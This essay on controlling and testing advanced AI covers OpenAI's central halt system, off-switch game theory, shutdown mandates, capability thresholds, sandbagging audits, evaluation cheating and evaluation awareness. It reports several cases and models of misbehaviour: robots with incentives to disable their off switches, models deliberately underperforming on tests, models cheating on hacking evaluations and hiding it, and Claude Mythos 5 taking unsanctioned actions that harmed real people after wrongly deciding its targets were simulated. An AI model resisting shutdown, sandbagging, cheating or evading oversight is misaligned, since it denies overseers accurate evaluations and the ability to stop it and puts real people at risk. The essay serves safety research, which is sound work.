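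Stopping the models is much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that connects every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room itself goes down, model output stops, just as a train's air brakes engage when they lose pressure. A model therefore can't keep running just by crashing the off switch, though it could still try to deceive the people or programs that decide whether to use it.

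Those 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the model. If the alert and the human review each take the full 30 minutes, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 tokens before that decision and another 3,500 while the stop takes effect. For a superintelligence, that hour could be far too long. Faster detection and review would shorten the delay much more than a faster halt.

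Some tripwires can stop training without waiting for human judgement. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's statement of November 18, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This is a better tripwire than a general search for suspicious behaviour because training is now offline. Harmless runs should never reach the internet, so there should be few false alarms.

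OpenAI says that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a task needs, though this varies a lot between tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster. It is closer to a sixth, since 20 units of monitoring accompany every 100 units of monitored work, and less if part of the cluster does something else. That is a lot of computing, but it would be far more if the detectors that run first, which use little, didn't limit which cases they pass on to the investigators, which use much more.

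The investigators also depend on evidence that may mislead them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Detectors that inspect internal activity don't have to rely on the written reasoning, which is a good reason to use them alongside the investigators.

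### Why a system might resist being switched off

All these arrangements depend on the off switch working when somebody uses it. In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote the address in *The Off-Switch Game* and ask whether a machine would let people switch it off.

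Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to resist shutdown. This is the usual answer to people who argue that a system would resist only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. As Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose people switch the robot off on one trip in twenty. It then delivers the coffee 95% of the time, but would deliver it every time if the switch didn't work. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee will therefore disable the switch if it can do so with little effort.

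This shows that the robot has an incentive to tamper with its off switch, though the incentive may be weak. Tampering takes effort, may fail and may provoke people into switching the robot off at once. If the risk of shutdown is one in a million, the robot may do better to just get the coffee. The incentive is strongest when a system expects people to dislike what it is about to do, which is also when people most need the switch to work.

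### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose making the machine uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It has three choices about an action whose value to the human is *U*. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

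Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a rational human who knows the action's value, the human allows it when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving its switch alone, because the human's decision tells it something it does not know. More generally, its incentive to wait is

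Δ = E[*π*(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The human's decision has to depend on whether the action is good. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is less than the robot would get by switching itself off. So the robot has to treat the human as a source of information, not merely as an obstacle.

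People also make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 14*e*, which stays above 0 as long as the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time. That is a generous allowance, but it shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
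|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the first row, a robot facing a hopeless human would switch itself off, and in the other rows it would bypass the human and act. A robot that is certain will bypass the human if there is any chance the human will make a mistake, because it expects to learn nothing from the human and thinks it could lose something by deferring.

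Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They accept that a machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a superintelligence may consider all of us as unreliable as the toddler. As it becomes more capable, it may become more certain of its conclusions and find more mistakes in ours, and both changes weaken its reason to wait for our decision.

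A partial answer is that even a robot that knew exactly what people valued might lack some fact about the world, such as that a child is behind the door it is about to open. If people are likely to know such facts, the robot still has a reason to let them stop it. This should hold for many ordinary robots, but it is less reassuring for a system that has read most of what people have written and watches the world through a million cameras.

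The result also depends on where the robot's probabilities come from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the action as the outcome of a lottery whose odds both players know. Real developers have no such odds to give their systems. If training leaves a system certain that people want something they don't, it behaves like the robot in the last row of the table. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates a human's preferences from signals the human sends. When the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and the paper advises against building such systems on models that don't account for their own uncertainty. The advice is sound, but an uncertain robot may still disable its switch.

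This is motivation selection, like training an agent to accept shutdown. The off-switch game shows what kind of motivation would let people keep a restriction they already have.

### Systems that ignore interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had a more modest goal in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted a reinforcement learning system to learn nothing from being interrupted.

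Their example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, people stop the robot and bring it in. Suppose sorting earns 6, fetching earns 10, and people interrupt half the trips outside, which then earn nothing. A robot that averages its past earnings will value fetching at 5, so it stays in and sorts. Interruptions meant to keep the robot dry have taught it to avoid the place where people interrupt it.

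Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. One common rule, Sarsa, updates the value of an action using what the robot actually did next, so forced stops lower that value. Another, Q-learning, uses the best action the robot could have taken next, so a forced stop leaves the estimate for fetching at 10 and the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also proved that even an idealised agent, able to learn any environment in a very broad class, can have this property, so high intelligence does not by itself force a system to resist interruption.

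This approach is weak because an indifferent system has no reason to keep its switch working. If the warehouse robot needs a length of copper wire and the nearest piece connects the off switch, the robot loses nothing by taking that piece. It also has no reason to report that the switch is broken, or to put a switch in any machine it builds. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot with the 60% action would give up almost 6 points of value to keep a reliable human in charge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a similar limit in earlier work by Nate Soares and others, which at best produced a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

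Indifference is still useful when people can physically protect the switch. A system that doesn't care about being interrupted will not try to break into a locked cabinet, but one that wants to avoid interruption might. Indifference is much less useful when the system designs its own hardware or writes the software that is supposed to stop it.

### One switch, many copies

A modern AI model may be harder to shut down than the machine with a power cable that Turing could picture. The model is a file of numbers, and its owner may run thousands of copies in several data centres at once. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and each attempt to stop one has a 99.9% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is only about 37%, and a surviving copy might be able to start more.

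Central control deals with much of this problem as long as every copy stays on the owner's machines. Control Room tracks the jobs on OpenAI's research infrastructure and requires output to stop when the central system goes down, so a failure of that system does not leave copies running. But central control cannot stop a copy on someone else's computer. A thief would have no reason to connect a stolen model to its owner's off switch, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them.

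Governments have taken up the idea anyway. On September 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on AI safety that required state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models by November 16 (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The order revived part of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but its final text covered only models and modified versions under the developer's control, not copies that had left the company.

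The order asked for recommendations but did not create a shutdown switch. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers, one of whom, Jason Goldman, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field. The resulting proposals appeared on November 18. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

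Requiring verification seems the most useful part. A company that has never tried to stop every copy of its model at once probably doesn't know whether it can, and a rehearsal would let it find out. A company may also hesitate to stop a product that earns it millions of dollars an hour, and giving officials the power to order a shutdown addresses that problem. But officials may hesitate too if hospitals and power companies depend on the model, and they have to consider false alarms just as developers do. The order would also take time to reach the company, on top of the time taken to notice the danger.

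Neither measure affects copies outside the company's control. If a model were stolen, the state would have to find the thief's computers, which may be in another country. If anyone could download the model, the state would have to find everyone who had done so, so it could more realistically use its authority before the company released the model.

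## Testing whether a system lacks a dangerous ability

Officials and developers can most easily stop a dangerous model before its release, but they first have to know it is dangerous. To find out, they now rely mostly on tests of what the model can do. If it can't cause a particular harm, its goals hardly matter for that harm, and the developer can skip the most burdensome restrictions.

### The inability argument

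The usual name for this reasoning is the inability argument. Applied to a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity, it goes as follows:

1. To cause the blackout, the system would need ability X, such as breaking into a well-defended network.
2. If the system had ability X, the test would reveal it.
3. The system failed the test.
4. Therefore, the system cannot cause the blackout.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the testers already know the test score, so the claims left to check are those about what the harm requires and what the test would reveal.

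A system might cause the blackout without ability X, for instance by persuading an engineer to switch off the power. Testers can add a test of persuasion, but they can only cover the routes they have thought of. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) imagine a language model that has also learned from genetic data and can spot a biological threat that people have missed, an ability nobody would have written a test for.

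It is even harder to show that the test would reveal the ability. Let *h* be the probability, before the test, that the system has the ability, and *d* the probability that the test reveals the ability if the system has it. If a system without the ability always fails, then the probability that a system has the ability despite failing is

*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *h*].

Suppose the probability that a system has the ability, *h*, is 50% before the test. If the test would reveal an existing ability 90% of the time (*d* = 90%) and the system doesn't show it, the probability falls to about 9%. If *d* is only 20%, the probability falls only to 44%. Nobody knows *d* for a real test of a new system. Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), therefore proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that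 development stop if they can't.

### Thresholds

AI companies build the inability argument into their safety frameworks. These policies list dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. At that point, the company can no longer rely on the model's inability and needs some other reason to think the model is safe.

OpenAI says a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. No test matches either description exactly, so testers have to judge how far results from simulated networks apply to real ones.

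The inability argument needs evidence that the dangerous ability is absent, so a company should prepare safeguards whenever it cannot rule the ability out. A company that waits for proof that the ability is present is relying on the argument without the evidence it requires. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level and began preparing safeguards to match. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI later released Astra as its first model to reach that threshold.

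### Why failure proves so little

A system that breaks into a network without cheating has shown that it can break into that network, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. There is also a formal proof that behaviour alone can't establish an upper bound.

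GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the cases in one test of a common kind of software flaw. Another group then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A company that had set its threshold at 50% would have wrongly concluded from the first test that the model was safely below it.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the best performance a system can give. They can do this in several ways:

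- They can write better prompts, for example by adding worked examples or asking the system to plan before it acts.
- They can supply tools, such as a program that runs the system's code, shows it the errors and lets it try again.
- They can fine-tune it on successful solutions to similar tasks.

Testers can also let the system work longer. When AISI tested models on a simulated company network, it plotted their progress against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million.

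Chance can also hide an ability, because testers can run only a few long attempts. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten failures are compatible even with a true success rate of about 26%. More attempts solve this problem, but they don't help if the system fails every time because the same tool is missing.

How good the elicitation has to be depends on the threat. If the threat is criminals, testers only need to get more out of the system than criminals could. Testers have some advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose these if somebody steals the model. If the threat is a system acting on its own, testers have to get as much out of it as it could get out of itself. That is a reasonable aim with a clumsy system, but with a superintelligence it would mean that people understood its abilities better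 than it did.

### Safety margins

Because tests can miss some of a system's ability, developers set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level, so that a system somewhat more capable than it appeared in testing is still safe. This margin also has to cover later gains in ability, whether from better tools for the same model or from a successor released before the next round of tests.

AISI's measurements show how quickly a safety margin can shrink. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks by how long human experts would need, and estimates the longest tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded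 its projections again.

Suppose the best model can complete four-hour tasks and the dangerous level is 32 hours, which is three doublings away. The developer has 24 months at the older rate and about 14 at the newer one. If better tools then double the length of task the model can complete, the 14 months shrink to about nine. All of these margins are based on the same test score, so a developer who reports a score without an assumed rate of progress hasn't said how large the margin is.

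The margin also assumes that a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one, as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two may appear at the same time, for example if both depend on some third skill. Developers may not be able to prevent this by leaving the dangerous skill out of training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

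Long tasks can make progress look especially sudden. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 73% of the time. Testers who record only whether the attack succeeded could see almost nothing in one generation of models and a serious threat in the next, so it is better to also count the steps each model completes.

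### Sandbagging

So far we have assumed that the system does its best. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability in a test. For a model, "deliberately" doesn't require a conscious plan. It means only that the model could do better and that whatever steers its choices holds the score down. A superintelligent chemist that had worked out how to make explosives could sandbag by giving the same vague answers as one that didn't know how.

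Safety margins offer little protection against sandbagging. Poor elicitation might hide half of a system's ability, but a system that deliberately underperforms can hide any amount of it.

Unlearning that only suppresses a model's knowledge can cause the same kind of misleading failure by accident.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reported how well testers could detect sandbagging in a contest at AISI between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five language models, two of which it had trained to do worse on some tests than they could. It kept a hidden key that restored those two models' full performance, so that a referee could confirm they had the ability. The other three models were honest, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives or switching between languages.

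The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It knew nothing about how the red team had made the models, but it could compare each one with a small model known to be honest. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, difficult science questions and noughts and crosses. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was, and it had to give evidence the referee could follow.

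For the first 160 hours of work, the blue team could question the models and inspect their internal activity. For another 80 hours, it could also train them. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was really doing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
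| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because of the rules for winning, but following its advice would still have meant releasing a sandbagger and holding back all three honest models.

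Yew, the most embarrassing case, was the small honest model that the blue team already had for comparison, with extra parts that only made it look bigger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so it read Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of deceit.

### What the ten methods found

The researchers tried ten methods. They used three (probes for sandbagging, added noise and sparse autoencoders) only after the game, when they knew the answers, so success with those would be weaker evidence.

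| Method | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Looked for mistakes that seemed deliberate | Missed Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Looked for instructions that raised the score | Often raised honest models' scores as much |
| User personas | Had the model write the user's messages, in case it gave itself away | Sandbaggers revealed no more than honest models |
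| Deception probes | Trained a simple detector on internal activity during true and false statements | Pointed to Cedar, missed Oak and reacted to harmless habits |
| Sandbagging probes | Trained the detector on examples of deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Added noise | Disturbed the model's numbers slightly to see whether its score rose | Small and inconsistent differences |
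| Sparse autoencoders | Broke internal activity into features that people can try to interpret | Some suspicious features, but no clear verdict |
| Training on the same test | Fine-tuned the model on one correct solution | Restored the full performance of both sandbaggers |
| Training on a different test | Checked whether the improvement carried over | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training against refusals | Fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests | Gave no gain, and most scores fell |

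Methods that relied on the models' visible behaviour did badly because Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a model that really was weaker. The automated reviewers also found patterns where there were none. One flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as a possible attempt to look average, because it was so close to half.

Deception probes would have done better. They gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the scores. This caution was understandable, since the probes also reacted to double negatives. Even a detector that works may not persuade anyone if nobody can confirm why it works.

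Training on the same test was by far the most effective method. A single worked solution was enough to bring each sandbagger at least up to its real level. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test, but later analysis showed it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so the training must also have raised its score above the level the key restored.

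Honest models improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Baobab, an honest model, gained ten points on the science questions, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. In noughts and crosses, most of the models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends on removing sandbagging. A developer who trains every model on the test before scoring it doesn't need to know which ones were sandbagging. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* still gives a good reason to detect it, since a model that sandbags may be deceiving people in other ways. It also notes that outside testers often lack the access they would need to train a model.

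### What this means for stronger systems

Fine-tuning on a correct solution requires somebody to have one. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that people can't train a system on examples of an attack that no human has discovered. A perfect example may also be impossible to write for open-ended work such as research, even when the task isn't superhuman.

Testers could instead train the system on tasks they can do, hoping that it also stops sandbagging on the ones they can't. This didn't work on Oak, which underperformed only at hacking, because training it on other tests didn't change its hacking score. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a worked solution, but somebody still has to judge the results, and it can reinforce good performance only if the system sometimes performs well. A system that recognised when it was being trained might also perform well in training and underperform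 elsewhere.

The game may exaggerate the difficulty in one respect. The red team had trained its models to underperform, so they didn't have to work out when or how to do it. A system that had to work this out might leave traces in its written reasoning. In an easier trial game, the blue team identified one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) found that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not trained to hide it, with no false alarms on two harmless models.

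*White Box Control at UK AISI* also reports that a search through past runs of AISI's ordinary tests found no evidence of sandbagging, though it did find some evaluation awareness, meaning that models recognized they might be under test. The search looked for overt signs of sandbagging, so it could have missed a model like Cedar, which showed none.

The auditing game can't provide a detection rate because it involved only ten models, including those in the trial, and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from the same original model. But the game does show that a motivated team can read thousands of answers from a system that is hiding an ability and still recommend the system. The models in the game were far weaker than today's best, and there is little reason to expect that auditing a superintelligence would be easier.

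### When the score is too high

Tests can also overstate ability when a model cheats by taking an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, such as looking up the answer online. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating on its hacking tests attempted it at least some of the time.

A high score proves an ability only after testers have checked how the system got it, because a system can score well by cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing its results, and is not aware of any that were inflated by cheating it missed. But cheating significantly affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models.

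Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because models did not consistently admit to it, and more than half the time they did not describe what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI uses another language model to look for cheating, but this monitor misses some cases, so its counts are minimums.

An inflated score is usually a safer mistake than a low one, because it leads to more caution than necessary. But a model that inflates its score by cheating has also shown some skill at getting around restrictions. One of AISI's tests was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert. It did no damage, and AISI has since strengthened its systems. A tester who recorded only that the model failed the intended task would have missed this more worrying ability.

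AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, but these models may cheat in ways that are harder to notice. If they do, a score could be too high because of cheating or too low because of sandbagging, and evaluators couldn't tell which from the score alone.

### When a test runs out

A test supports the inability argument only while systems fail it. In April 2026, a system completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network, for the first time. AISI reports that the system, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

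AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (quoted in Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

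The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are good reasons not to conclude that any customer could use the model to break into a bank. But the inability argument still doesn't hold, because nobody has shown that the model would fail against an alert security team.

A perfect score also doesn't show how much further a model could go. A model that can barely solve Zero Energy and one that could solve something ten times harder both get 12 out of 12. Testers need tasks that the model still fails, and some remain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra at the easiest level, from 15% to 30% at the next, and from 17% to 39% at the third. Neither model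 solved any challenges at the top level. These results show the change between the two models much better than a jump from no successes to all successes would, and they leave room to measure the next model.

But harder tests take months to build, and models may surpass them in the meantime. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now rather than wait for a harder test. In Carlsmith's terms, this hardens the broader environment, which still helps after a model has gained the ability.

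Anthropic has had a similar problem in testing whether its models could automate AI research. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best tests built from set tasks had reached their limit, and that it still rated the risk as low but with noticeably less confidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic did not adequately support an earlier assessment that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

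### Safe because it is weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers misalignment, here meaning harmful goals or tendencies that a model's developer did not intend. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without being noticed. One limitation the company lists is that these abilities might be greater than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

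METR published its review of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour, and they doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light, and the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

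Their agreement is therefore less comforting than it sounds. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, a 1% chance of being able to act on them and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.025%. If a later model is certainly able to act on such goals and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%, a hundred times higher. The developer is as careful as before, but the earlier risk was low mainly because the model was unlikely to be able to act on dangerous goals.

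A superintelligent system is by definition not weak, so any safety would have to come from something other than a failed test of skill. A developer who now relies on a system's weakness needs a replacement before that weakness is gone, and the available replacements are the safeguards and training in which Jurkovic and colleagues had less confidence.

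## Whether good behaviour in a test carries over

A developer who can no longer argue that a system is too weak to do harm has to argue that it won't do the harm it could do. That argument depends on the system's tendency, which is what it does when it has the chance, as distinct from its ability, which is what it can do. A locksmith, for example, could open every door in the street, but the neighbours trust the locksmith not to.

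Restrictions still help with a capable system, but each one assumes that the system can't get around it, and this becomes harder to believe as the system improves. Where restrictions can no longer guarantee safety, it has to depend on how the system tends to behave. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a shift at Anthropic from "can it escape" to "will it?"

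A test of whether a system is able to do something can be quite artificial. A system that opens an exact copy of a lock can open the lock itself, and one success is enough to show this. A test of how a system tends to behave has to resemble real use, because tendencies depend on circumstances, and one well-behaved run is hardly any evidence of how the system usually behaves.

### How little a clean record shows

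Suppose a system behaves well in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but the record can't show that. A developer who wants to bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses needs three million clean runs.

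The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios a hundred times each, and the system does the same thing in every run of a given scenario, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

Testers also have to decide which runs to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set that this scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents but no others as severe, or one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower, but it includes many runs in which the model may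 have had no opportunity to do anything similar. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they were hardly independent.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how close each pass came to failing. A language model's choice of words is partly random, so a request it refuses in a test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability and use it to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

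They measure the elicitation probability of each test request, either by asking many times or by reading the probabilities of particular words from the model. They then look at how the highest values grow with the number of requests. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, they found that roughly

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

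For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the chance has gone from −6 to −4, two-thirds of its previous value. If it is multiplied by two-thirds again each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. Testers who sent 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

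Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their main test of forecasts for the single riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. This reduction is useful, especially because underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

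The method and the 3/*n* bound both assume that requests in the test and in real use come from the same distribution. Someone who tests a model only in English learns little about how it behaves in Swahili, but can fix this by adding tests in Swahili. The problem is much harder if the system can tell tests from real use.

### Evaluation awareness

In one AISI experiment, an agent worked out that it was in a sandboxed test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, from AISI's setup and from what it knew about the institute's work. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

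If a system behaves differently when it classifies a run as a test, repeating the test won't show how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96% of tests and 10% of real uses as tests, it will misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 4.5% of real uses. In 3,000 test runs, testers would see about six failures and might expect 2,000 in a million real uses, when the true number would be 45,000. Sandbagging can rely on the same recognition, but it hides an ability rather than a tendency to misbehave.

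Even a model that suspects every test can be tested reliably if the suspicion never changes its behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI researchers then studied the model in simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting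 were simulated, and that it frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a system that too readily decides that people aren't real is dangerous around real people. Good conduct deserves less weight, because it is evidence only to the extent that the system would have behaved the same way if it hadn't suspected a test.

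### Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, before the July incident, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

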